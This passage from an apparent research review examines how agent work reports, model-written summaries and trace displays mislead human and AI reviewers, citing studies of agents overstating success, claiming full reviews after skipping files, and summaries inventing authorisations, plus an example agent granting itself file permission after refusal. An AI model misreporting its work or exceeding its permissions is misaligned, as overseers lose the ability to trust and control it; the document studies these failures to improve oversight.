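| Left files out without saying so | 19% | 42% |
| Left files out and claimed a full review | 36% | 58% |

The agents that admitted the gap missed the most defects, but their readers knew to look again, whereas readers of the reports in the bottom row had been told that nothing remained to check. The rates probably overstate how common the problem is in everyday work, because Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding after simpler ones failed to produce the behaviour reliably. A language model also sorted the reports into admissions, omissions and false claims.

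In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports of everyday work from SWE-chat and checked them by hand against the records. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%). They also sorted 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after users challenged them, and about 69% of these overstated what the work had achieved. In one session, the agent merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded to the wrong copy of the project, so the user did not get the change they wanted. The tests and the upload were real, which would have made the report more convincing.

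*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* puts severe overselling at 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. This is compatible with the higher figure from Yang and colleagues, who counted every unsupported claim, even a wrong total in a list of tasks, and who counted reports rather than whole sessions. Someone who relies on these reports should expect frequent errors, most of them minor.

### Who writes the summary

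The agent under review wrote all the reports discussed so far. This is convenient, because the agent already has the record and can summarise it with almost no effort. But any tendency it has to overstate success affects both its work and its report of that work.

Agents also write summaries for themselves. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task the agent periodically summarises its record and continues from the summary. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examines whether these handoff summaries invent rules. In new test runs, two AI readers confirmed that 1.2% to 2.4% of readable summaries contained a restriction that the record contradicted, and that 0.1% to 1.3% contained a false authorisation. They read only the summaries that an automatic rule had flagged, so the true rates may be higher. An invented authorisation could mislead a reviewer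 who starts reading partway through a trace. The invoice agent's permission change would look approved, and the evidence that nobody had approved it would be in the part the reviewer had not read.

Summaries usually cover only a selection of a system's behaviour. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, reviewers read some transcripts from each model across a range of task difficulties and noted what stood out, so that part of the analysis left out anything found only in the other transcripts. Human judgements of individual claims are also less settled than "hand-checked" implies. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich allowed "partly supported" as an answer in an earlier round of coding, it accounted for 77% of the judgements. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the two people agreed 82% of the time on whether a report gave enough detail to answer a question.

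A separate AI model can read far more than a person can, and it did not do the work it describes. Its account may still not be independent, because METR's team found that GPT-5.6 Sol slipped into the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts it read.

### How Docent turns traces into a report

Docent, the transcript-analysis tool from Transluce, uses models as authors at several stages. Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, part of the tool's documentation, includes an example that finds the mistakes agents made across a collection of traces:

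1. The user puts a question to a coding agent, which writes a short program called an analysis plan.
2. A database query selects the material, in this case 100 transcripts.
3. A language model reads each transcript separately and writes one or two sentences about any mistakes. The same step can work as a search if the prompt asks whether a certain behaviour occurred and requires an answer of "match" or "no match" with an explanation.
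4. A second query gathers the 100 short answers.
5. A model reads those answers together and sorts the mistakes into five to ten groups. The user can have it divide each group further until the problems are specific enough to fix.

The coding agent can then write a report that cites the runs behind each claim. The user can open the plan, see the prompt and result of every step, and follow a claim back to the transcripts.

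Each step can lose information. The query in the example takes the first 100 transcripts by ID, and no model reads the rest. By default, the reading model is not given a run's metadata, which may include the run's score. It is prompted to look for mistakes, so it might pass over a permission change that achieved the agent's goal. The model that forms the groups is given only the reading model's short answers, so it cannot recover what they left out.

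According to Transluce, a step can cite only its direct inputs, not the items that earlier steps cited. A claim about a group of mistakes can therefore point to the short answers, which the reader has to open to reach the passages in the transcripts. Citations also help only with claims that are in the report, so a reader can't use them to notice a missing claim.

Transluce warns that models are more likely to invent answers when the transcripts lack the information needed to answer a question. A model asked to compare two traces is also likely to report a difference whether or not one exists, as one of METR's AI agents did. Transluce recommends having the model assess each trace separately and then comparing the results yourself.

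### How accurate model-written summaries are

Most checks of Docent and similar tools concern the items they flag. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), people reviewed samples of runs that Docent had flagged for a particular behaviour. They agreed with 87% of 49 flags on one set of tasks and with all 31 on another. The researchers did not measure how often Docent missed the behaviour, because finding misses in long transcripts takes much more work. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each case of successful cheating that its own transcript tool found, but it warns that the tool may have missed others.

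Acting on a finding can confirm it without further reading. Docent flagged software packages missing from the test environment of a hacking benchmark. Transluce added them, and GPT-4o's solve rate rose from 68.6% to 78%. This works for faults in the test set-up, but it would not settle whether an agent had deceived someone.

Yang and colleagues did measure misses, but in a narrower task. They gave GPT-6 Astra the agents' reports and traces and asked it to find false or unsupported claims. With a one-sentence request, it found 60% of those that people had marked. With a procedure built around the kinds of false claim the researchers had already catalogued, it found 87%, and 91% of its flags were right. The improvement came from telling the model what to look for, so the higher figure may not hold for new kinds of error. The model was also checking statements in the reports, which is easier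 than working out what a report should have included.

*A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) compares 28 models' summaries of ordinary conversations and finds that models that reason before answering write more complete summaries but not more faithful ones. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 95.3% for faithfulness without reasoning and 93.9% with it. Agent traces are much longer and consist largely of commands and their output, so these percentages may not apply to summaries of them.

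There is still little evidence on long traces. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends that evaluators test a model's judgements against human review of transcripts they did not use to write the model's instructions. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) acknowledges that much of the current advice rests on informal experiments and anecdotal experience.

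Xu and colleagues came closest to testing the whole task. At 129 points in coding sessions, they replaced the agent's reports with new ones of about the same length, generated from the full record. Scores on the questions rose from 67% to 75%, so the original reports could have supported more correct answers without being longer. Directing the rewrite towards particular kinds of information did not detectably raise scores further. Even reports written from the full record did not support correct answers to about a quarter of the questions at that length.

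## What reviewers miss when they check an agent from a summary

Most tests of agents' reports used AI models as readers, so they don't show how well people can judge an agent's work from a summary. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm who were familiar with agents. The participants checked the work of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research system whose agent browses the web and runs code for a user. Its standard trace shows the agent's plan, a written description of every action and a short summary of each group of actions, beside a series of screenshots.

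### The aquarium task

In the first study, participants used the standard trace while the agent worked on three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family with two adults and children aged five and two would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets if they went four times in a year. Ten of the twelve completed attempts at this task ended with a wrong answer.

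The calculation itself is simple. If the two-year-old gets in free, it is:

Saving = 4 × (2a + c) − p

Here a is the price of an adult day ticket, c is the price of the five-year-old's ticket, and p is the total price of the passes. A $5 error in the child's ticket price changes the saving by $20, and a $5 error in the adult ticket price changes it by $40. The answer is still believable in either case.

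The most common problem, which occurred in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

The agent also made choices that the question left open. It assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the time. Both asked for resident prices, but the agent failed to apply them. Ticket prices also varied by day. Three participants noticed this, and one wanted to use the average price, one the highest price and one the weekend price. The researchers counted the agent's default choices as correct unless a participant had asked for something else, so an unnoticed assumption about residency did not by itself make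 an answer wrong.

These defaults seem to have depended on the layout of the website. The aquarium's site makes visitors tick a box to claim residency, and the agent consistently left it unticked. The Seattle Children's Museum lists all its prices on one page, and there the agent consistently assumed the family lived in Washington.

The other two tasks went better. One of nine attempts to order a pizza failed, after a participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The log showed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held two. Five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes were wrong, usually because the agent had not scrolled down to the appetizers.

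The ten wrong answers out of 12 reflect the person and the agent together, so they include cases where the person saw a problem but could not get the agent to fix it. The study tested no other display, so it can't show how much the trace contributed. But nine of the 12 participants complained that the material was wordy, repetitive or hard to connect to anything meaningful. Several looked mainly at the final answer. One participant noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, but said "I'm just gonna trust it" and carried on.

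### Three summaries of a finished task

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed three shorter displays. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The cited text explained the answer in a few sentences, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The specification's first list gave the requirements for a correct answer, each with a box that was checked if the agent had met it. Its second list gave the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a family buying museum passes did not want to bring guests.

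Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, used all three displays to judge tasks that the agent had already finished. They could mark each result as correct or incorrect, or say they had too little information to tell. The full trace was always available beside the summary. Each display had its own three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
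|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited text | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

*Counts calculated from the published percentages. Times include thinking aloud and typing answers.*

Only six judgements separate the best display from the worst, though the differences look large. The researchers gave no confidence intervals. A rough calculation that treats every judgement as independent gives 95% intervals of 22% to 59% for the flowchart and 45% to 81% for the specification, which overlap. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because each person made two of the judgements for each display.

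A bigger problem is that no two displays shared a task, so the specification's errors may just have been easier to spot. One wrong answer in the specification was that no gyms near Tompkins Square Park in New York offered classes before 7 a.m., when three did. One wrong answer in the cited text was also "none available". Both wrong answers in the flowchart were definite results, which people may find harder to doubt.

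The scoring also differed between displays. During the study, the researchers realised that "insufficient information" was a reasonable response to some tasks, and the first author decided which ones before analysing the results. That response counted as correct for both wrong answers shown with cited text, but for only one of the two shown with each of the other displays. Cited text may therefore have performed worse than its middle position suggests.

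People also spent about two minutes longer on each task with the specification and consulted the original trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the cited text. Some disliked not being able to see the order of events. The specification may have helped partly because it was harder to follow, if that sent people back to the trace.

On average, participants liked the specification best and the full trace least. But when the researchers asked eight of them which display would best support checking, those eight ranked the full trace first.

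### A combined display with more confidence and the same misses

For the final study, the researchers built the specification into the full trace. Clicking a requirement or assumption scrolled to the passage and screenshot behind it. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it.

Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the standard trace. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. The researchers balanced the order of the displays and which tasks appeared with each, which removes the main weakness of the earlier comparison. Participants could browse the web freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per task.

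The effects below are differences between the average results, measured in standard deviations with a correction for small samples (a statistic called Hedges' g).

| Measure | Standard trace | Combined display | Effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
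| Confidence, all answers (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence in wrong answers they accepted | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
| Confidence in right answers they accepted | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

The interval for accuracy runs from a moderate loss to a large gain, so the study doesn't establish whether the display helped. In the published averages, people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display. They also rejected two of the 24 right answers with the standard trace and none with the combined display. The apparent gain of four percentage points therefore came entirely from fewer false alarms.

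According to the abstract, the new design reduced the time people spent finding errors. The average fell by 41 seconds, but the interval includes zero. The comparison covers only errors that people found, and people could have found easier errors with one display than with the other. The balanced design does not rule this out, because the groups being compared formed afterwards. Faster error finding is plausible, since participants said the links made the trace easier to navigate, but 13 judgements with each display are too few to establish it.

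The evidence that confidence rose when people accepted wrong answers is suggestive at best. It has the same weakness, with only 11 judgements on each side, and its interval barely excludes zero. The other eight published intervals all include zero.

If the effect is real, though, it is worrying. With the standard trace, people were 1.4 points less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one. With the combined display, this difference disappeared, so low confidence was no longer a sign that an approval needed rechecking.

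*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports another experiment in which people's confidence did not track their accuracy. Participants answered 37% of questions correctly by themselves and 50% after seeing an AI system's answer. Adding an explanation to the answer did not make them any more accurate, but their confidence rose over the course of the experiment.

### Why a sensible process is persuasive

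Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think people take a reasonable-looking process as evidence that the result is right. In the comparison of the three summaries, half the participants defended a wrong answer this way at least once. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable".

A careful person would answer the aquarium question by looking up the ticket prices and the price of a pass, multiplying by four and subtracting. The agent's mistake was in one of the numbers. A diagram of the steps wouldn't reveal it, because the diagram looks the same whether the agent found the child's ticket price or guessed it.

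Judging an answer by the agent's process is reasonable. Participants also cited a sensible process when they accepted correct answers, and they used the process to find errors. In one task, the agent had to find hikes recommended by people with children, and a participant looking at a flowchart noticed that it had never checked whether the hike reviewers had children. The flowchart exposed this error because a whole step was missing. It helps much less when the agent takes the right step but does it badly.

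People may adopt this habit with or without a summary. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), some readers of long model reasoning said they first asked whether the plan was reasonable. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. It also cites research in which people took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy.

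A much larger experiment supports part of the explanation. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one picture with a short scenario, an AI model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the model's reasoning. They had planted one kind of error in some of the reasoning and left the rest sound. Participants said whether they saw a factual or logical error.

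| Reasoning shown | Share of people who flagged an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| A necessary step left out | 39.4% |
| An invented detail | 66.3% |
| A contradiction | 69.0% |

Treating each group as a single reviewer gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.75 for missing steps and 1.5 for contradictions. A contradiction gives the reader two statements that clash, while an account with a missing step has nothing visibly wrong in it.

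People who agreed with the verdict flagged fewer errors. Agreement may have made them less likely to notice errors, or noticing errors may have led others to disagree. The evidence on tone is stronger because the researchers assigned tone at random. Confident phrases such as "without doubt" reduced the odds of someone flagging an error by roughly 40% compared with neutral wording, but had almost no effect on how much people said they trusted the system. Park and colleagues chose moral questions partly because readers cannot easily look up the answer, so a reviewer who can check a fact, such as a ticket price, is in a better position than the people in the study.

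### Check marks that repeat the agent's errors

With the combined display, participants were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted than with the standard trace. A plausible process does not fully explain this, since participants cited one less often to justify wrong answers than they had with the three summaries. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green check marks may have contributed.

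The researchers made all the annotations by hand. If the agent claimed in its trace that it had met a requirement, they always marked the requirement with a check mark, even when the claim was false. The check mark therefore added no evidence to the agent's claim, but it looked like somebody else's verdict. One participant said the check mark made the system seem "100% confident."

The study can't confirm this explanation, because no participants used the same display without the check marks. The links, the highlighting or the extra material might also have made people feel they had been thorough. Participants often verified what was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere. Several easy checks that found no problem could raise confidence on their own.

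The researchers made the annotations by hand. Software that wrote them automatically would sometimes highlight the wrong passage or miss an assumption, which would probably make the display less useful than the one people tested. But because the annotations had to follow the trace, the check marks could not correct the agent. A separate checker might have put a red cross where the researchers had to put a green check mark.

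Whether a closer check would help depends on what the checker looks at. In the failed pizza order, the log did not match the cart, so reading the log more carefully would not have helped. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) tested AI verifiers on planted cases of this kind, where the agent's claims did not match the final state of the system it had worked on. Two verifiers that could read the trace scored −0.27 and −0.94, on a scale where a negative score means flagging sound runs more often than faulty ones. A verifier that compared the trace with the final state scored 0.90.

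Sometimes the trace itself contains evidence that contradicts the agent's error. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 72% of the failed runs in one collection included such evidence before the failure occurred, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. In 44 runs, a checking step approved something faulty. The missed checks ranged from the source of a claimed fact to whether the agent was working on the task the user had set.

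A reviewer might look for signs that the agent checked its own work, but people find this hard to judge. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), two people read the same 40 traces and agreed only modestly on whether the agent had verified anything, with a kappa of 0.29 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

The list of assumptions may be the more valuable half of the specification, since it tells people about choices they would not otherwise know the agent had made. Participants praised the list, and two used it to find errors. Somebody still has to produce it, and *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a benchmark for AI monitors that try to do so by finding the consequential choices an agent did not mention and pointing to the evidence for each.

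All participants in the three studies (36 places in total) were employees of a large technology firm, and they judged single answers from one system. They knew they had to decide whether each answer was correct, and in the final study they could redo the task themselves in a browser. The researchers think this may have made the results for the two displays more similar. Several participants said they would not go to that trouble in everyday use, so people at work might catch fewer errors than these participants did.

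### Where 71 reviews of faulty code ended

The browsing studies recorded whether people caught an error, but not at what point a review failed. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) followed the review process in programming, where 36 people each used a coding agent to write six short Python functions. Participants could see all the code, so the study did not test summaries, but they also got a simple verdict from automatic tests, much like the check marks.

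The researchers controlled the agent's output so that two of each participant's six functions were correct, two had a defect that made the tests fail, and two had a silent defect that the tests did not detect. Each function had to pass the tests before participants could hand it in, and the instructions warned them that the tests covered only basic functionality.

One function was meant to calculate what each gym member owed from approved charges, refunds and cancellations, but it silently ignored refunds. For a member with a $40 charge and a $40 refund, it returned $40 instead of zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal the defect, but testing a refund would.

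One silent-defect task had no usable result, which left 71 cases. People fixed the defect in 28 of them (39%).

| Where the review ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| The person relied on the required tests alone | 6 |
| The person made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| The person tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| The person produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
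| The person recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| The person fixed it after a check aimed at the requirements | 26 |
| The person fixed it in another way | 2 |

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than run the required tests. The most common failure, in 23 cases, was checking without looking for a particular problem, such as by asking the agent to "check" its own code. When people tested a risk specific to the task, they fixed the defect in 26 of 40 cases.

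Five people had the proof on their screens but did not see what it meant, so better access to the record would not have helped them. Similarly, some participants in the aquarium task could have opened the right screenshot and still not known that residents paid less.

The stages depend on what the researchers could observe, so someone who read the code carefully without testing anything would look less thorough than they were. Two people classified a sample of the participants' messages and agreed on 75% of them, so a few cases might belong in a neighbouring row. The total of 28 fixes does not depend on these classifications.

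The result also depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. People fixed the refund defect in nine of 12 cases, but they fixed the defect that made the function merge back-to-back gym classes in only one of 12. A different set of six tasks could have produced a much higher or lower total.

People were again often confident when they were wrong. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the function met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Many seem to have relied on the tests. One participant said that when the checks passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) spoke to 17 experienced developers, some of whom also treated test results as a guarantee that an agent's code was right. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers,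 but Dissanayake and colleagues observed the same behaviour in a separate group.

People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other. On a five-point scale, they rated their checking an average of 0.93 points more thorough for the defect they fixed. But they gave these ratings after finishing the task, and finding a defect may itself make a review feel thorough.

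### What improved in the second round

Participants did three tasks, saw how their solutions had performed, and then did three more. They fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second.

| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 cases) | Round 2 (35 cases) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the required tests | 92% | 91% | not given |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 50% | 63% | 0.170 |
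| Produced evidence of the defect | 42% | 57% | 0.078 |
| Recognised the defect | 31% | 54% | 0.005 |
| Fixed the defect | 28% | 51% | 0.009 |

*The p-values take account of differences in difficulty between tasks. Values below 0.05 are conventionally significant.*

When people had produced evidence of the defect, they recognised it in 19 of 20 cases in the second round, up from 11 of 15 in the first, although they did not check more often. Well-aimed checks also increased, but that could be due to chance.

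Either feedback or practice may have caused the improvement, because every participant received feedback. Some participants also became suspicious of the experiment, and one concluded after the first round that there "might be a trap in the questions". A professional reviewer might not have that reason to look harder. Average confidence on the silent-defect tasks fell only from 4.17 to 4.09, even after participants had seen their own failures.

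A visible failure may briefly sharpen attention. People fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a function that had failed its tests, but in only 1 of 11 when they worked on one correct function in between. The pattern needs a larger test, because only six people contributed those 11 cases and having seen a visible failure earlier made no overall difference to how often people caught silent defects. Four of every six functions in this study started out faulty, whereas someone auditing a capable AI system may read hundreds of sound traces between faults, so the effect, if real, would matter a good deal for audits.

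## Views that open with an overview and show detail on request

A layered view should suit someone auditing hundreds of traces, because they can skip the routine ones and spend their time on the rest. But it only works if something prompts them to open the section that contains the fault.

### The argument for layers

The case for layers depends on three assumptions: that most readers need little of the detail, that those who need more will know they do, and that they will then open the right part of the record.

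Readers need little detail for many jobs. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that recommends changing the dose of a medicine. A list of scores for the patient's age, blood pressure and kidney function shows how the system reached its recommendation, but a practitioner needs to know why the change makes medical sense. That reason appears nowhere in the list, so a good first layer has to do more than shorten the layers below it.

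An overview can also give too little detail. In an eye-tracking experiment reported in *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026), one-line notices about the use of AI in news articles made readers' eyes rest longer and jump more often. Detailed notices did not have this effect. The researchers suggest that the short notices left readers unsure what the AI had done. Readers' own workload ratings did not differ, and in interviews they favoured notices that offered more detail on demand.

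It is much less safe to assume that readers will know when they need more detail. In the outline of the invoice repair, the permission change is under a heading about editing the tax calculation. The heading would be the same if the agent had always had permission, so it gives readers no reason to open the section. A reader who opens only sections that look odd will therefore miss the change, whereas opening two of the six sections at random would give a one in three chance of finding it.

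Some professional reviewers will be suspicious enough to open sections that look fine, but they can't open every section of every trace without losing the time that the layers were meant to save. A better safeguard is to put warnings in the first layer, such as a mark beside any section in which the agent changed a permission. That would work for this fault, but only if somebody thought of permissions beforehand.

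Even a reader who wants more detail may open the wrong part. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) argues that letting people explore explanations unsupervised cannot guarantee that they learn what they need to know. The paper adds that the order in which people see explanations affects how they interpret them. Someone who reaches step 212 through a heading about editing may well assume the permission change is an ordinary part of editing.

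### The mood meter

Since the Xerox Star and early word processors, interface designers have hidden advanced controls so that beginners make fewer mistakes. *Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) applied the same idea to explanations of AI predictions.

Springer and Whittaker built a program called the E-meter, which rated how positive or negative a piece of writing was as the person typed. Its simple model gave each of 600 words a positive or negative weight and calculated the rating from the ones that appeared. On a scale of 0 to 100, its ratings were off by about 16 points on average.

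One version of the E-meter showed only a gauge with the overall rating, while the other also coloured each word according to its weight. In the first study, 74 people used both versions to write about an emotional experience. Beforehand, they expected the version with coloured words to be slightly more accurate. Afterwards, they split evenly, with 37 preferring each version. Thirteen people called the colours distracting, although scores on a workload questionnaire were the same for both versions.

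The gauge on its own hid the model's mistakes about individual words. One participant had used the word "isolated" to express their most negative thought, and the coloured version marked it as unimportant. "I couldn't get past that," the participant wrote. The gauge used the same model but didn't show how it had treated the word. About a quarter of those who preferred the gauge said they liked it because it considered the whole text and not just single words, which was untrue.

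Springer and Whittaker suggest that people may benefit from a simplified first view that hides potential errors, because it helps them form a rough idea of how the system works. They wanted to make people more willing to accept such systems. But a reviewer is looking for errors, so a first view that makes a system seem better than it is defeats the purpose of the review.

The detail could also mislead people. In a second study, with 12 students, several thought the model was wrong to treat the word "I" as slightly negative. Springer and Whittaker defend the model, citing research that links frequent use of "I" to low mood. Four of the 12 also saw a conflict between the gauge and the colours. They had assumed that the rating compared the number of positive and negative words, but a single strongly negative word could outweigh several mildly positive ones. In a review, misunderstandings like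 these would produce false alarms.

Six of the students saw the coloured words only after they had finished writing, when they pressed a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?". One then tried to press it again and, on learning that there was nothing more to see, said, "I want bullet points to tell me why it works the way it does." From this exchange, Springer and Whittaker developed their proposal for a view in which each press reveals more:

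1. The overall rating.
2. A sentence explaining that the rating comes from the weights of the words.
3. The few words that counted most.
4. More of the words that counted.
5. Details of the model and the data behind it.

Springer and Whittaker did not test this design. The students pressed the button during an interview with a researcher, so the study does not show how often people would press it on their own. Springer and Whittaker also cite research suggesting that people settle for a rough and often inaccurate idea of a situation unless they care deeply about the decision or something is strikingly odd. They offer this as a reason to start simple, but it also implies that people will leave the lower layers closed when a fault produces a first layer that looks ordinary.

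### Arithmetic solutions in four formats

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had 125 students check a language model's solutions to school arithmetic problems. Each solution had four to seven steps. Students judged ten solutions in one format, and when they thought a solution was wrong, they also had to say which step contained the error.

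The baseline was plain text. The three interactive formats placed a summary of the problem beside the solution, gave each quantity its own colour, and had buttons for moving through the steps. One kept the solution as text, another presented it as lines of code, and the third showed it as a diagram.

| Format | Judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
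| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

The first column of results is easy to misread. Nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so a student who answered "incorrect" every time would have scored 90%, which is better than the average with any of the formats. The abstract calls the figures error detection rates, but they also include the one correct solution that each student saw. If H is the hit rate and F is the false alarm rate, then:

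Share judged correctly = 0.9 × H + 0.1 × (1 − F)

False alarms barely affect this score. Suppose students wrongly rejected 10% of the correct solutions with plain text and 40% with the diagram. Given the published scores, the hit rates would then be about 72% and 88%, and sensitivity (d′) would have fallen from about 1.9 to 1.4 even though the score rose by 12 points. Nothing suggests that these invented false alarm rates are the real ones, but with one correct solution per student, each format had only about 30 chances for a false alarm, too few to measure the rate well.

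The second column is better evidence, because a student who rejects everything still has to pick the faulty step. Students identified that step 13 to 19 percentage points more often with the interactive formats than with plain text, and all three differences were statistically significant. The improvement is therefore probably real, although the paper's statistics need checking. Zhou and colleagues report the same overall test result (13.12, p = 0.004) for accuracy, for finding the faulty step and for time, which is very unlikely to be right for all three. No two formats differed significantly in time.

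The study is weaker evidence for layers than for good layout. The interactive formats had no optional deeper level, because their buttons led through the same steps that plain text showed all at once. The code format showed its later steps from the start, yet students did about as well with it as with the other two. The colours, the summary or the side-by-side layout may have helped more than the gradual reveal. Zhou and colleagues chose the nine-to-one ratio to cover nine kinds of error without tiring people, and they acknowledge the imbalance as a limitation.

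### Coding traces as diagrams

*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes VibeTrace, a tool that comes closer to a layered view. The tool splits a coding agent's work into cards, one for each stage. Each card shows the agent's actions as a chain of icons, with totals for time and cost. Pointing at an icon shows what the action did and what it returned, and selecting the icon opens the matching part of the full record.

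Twenty people with experience of coding agents answered ten multiple-choice questions, each about a different excerpt from a real coding session. They saw five excerpts in VibeTrace and five as the ordinary text output of OpenCode, the agent software. They answered 95% of the questions correctly with VibeTrace, compared with 76% with the text, and took an average of 44 seconds instead of 100. Both differences were significant.

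The questions were about what the agent had done, where an error had occurred or what had caused it. A person who reads "Where did the error occur?" already knows that there is an error. The answer options also name the candidates, so the reader only has to recognise the cause, rather than think of it. VibeTrace also marks failed actions in red, and Yan and colleagues did not test the plain text with the same marking, so some of the gain may come from the colour alone.

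For example, one of the eight experts who later tried the tool had asked an agent to compare two interface designs and write up the result as a web page. Three red icons appeared in one branch of the diagram, and he opened each one. The first marked a search tool's usage limit, which had done no harm. To find out how the other two had affected the outcome, he skipped the steps in between and opened the last icon, which held a summary of the run. There he learned that the agent lacked the tool for writing files.

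The red icons served as the warning signs on which the argument for layers depends. They would also help with the invoice repair, because the agent first tried to edit the file and was refused, and that refusal would appear in red right next to the permission change. But if the agent had changed the permission before trying to edit, every action would have succeeded and nothing would be red. VibeTrace can also size icons by how long each action took, which would make the permission change's icon small because the change takes a fraction of a second.

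Even so, the permission change would at least have its own icon, because VibeTrace builds its diagram from logged actions. An outline written by a language model could leave the change out of its upper layers. Before designing VibeTrace, Yan and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of coding agents, who distrusted the agents' own summaries and preferred evidence of what the agents had actually done.

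### Reasoning traces in blocks

Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *RETRACE*, tested an outline that readers can expand for detail. Their tool, ReTrace, displays the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A second model sorts the reasoning into up to four phases, from defining the problem to the final answer, and summarises each phase in a sentence. Clicking a phase opens shorter summaries of its parts, and clicking those opens the original text.

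Eighteen people each read three traces, one as plain text and one in each of ReTrace's two views, a set of blocks and a timeline. The traces came from a word problem, a reading question and a logic puzzle. People described the model's strategy better with either ReTrace view (median score 1.5 out of 2) than with plain text (1), which one participant compared to "a book without chapters". They also rated both views as less demanding than plain text, though only the difference between the blocks and the text was significant (12.5 against 20.5 on a 100-point scale).

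The blocks and the timeline did not help people judge whether the model's answer was right. People were correct in 17 of 18 cases with the text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. The problems were easy, as Felder and colleagues point out, so there was almost no room to improve. People also did not finish faster with the blocks or the timeline.

Other results also depended on what the first layer displayed. When people estimated the share of the reasoning that the model had spent checking itself, their median error was 14.6 percentage points with plain text and 0.3 with either view. Both views displayed that share, so this mostly tested whether people could read it off. When people were asked to find the step where the model became confident of its answer, 13 of 18 succeeded with the blocks, 11 with the text and 8 with the timeline. Both views labeled statements of confidence, but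 readers saw the label only after opening a phase.

The layouts also affected how important each phase looked. Felder and colleagues warn that the blocks make all phases look equally important because the blocks start at the same size. In the timeline, a phase's width is proportional to its number of steps, so a short but important phase is easy to overlook. A permission change that takes three steps out of 300 would get 1% of the width.

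### Crossing the amount of detail with the way it appears

These studies changed the layout, the colours and the summaries together, so they cannot isolate the effect of revealing detail gradually. Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, varied the amount of detail separately from how it was revealed. They had 32 people read about the data behind an AI system that recommended homes. The explanation was either a summary or a detailed account, and it appeared either all at once or in stages.

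According to the abstract, the detailed account was more demanding to read, but people preferred it and reported understanding and trusting the system more. Revealing the material in stages did not effectively reduce the load, though people felt they had learned more. That feeling should not reassure a review team much, since reviewers who feel thorough can still miss the fault.

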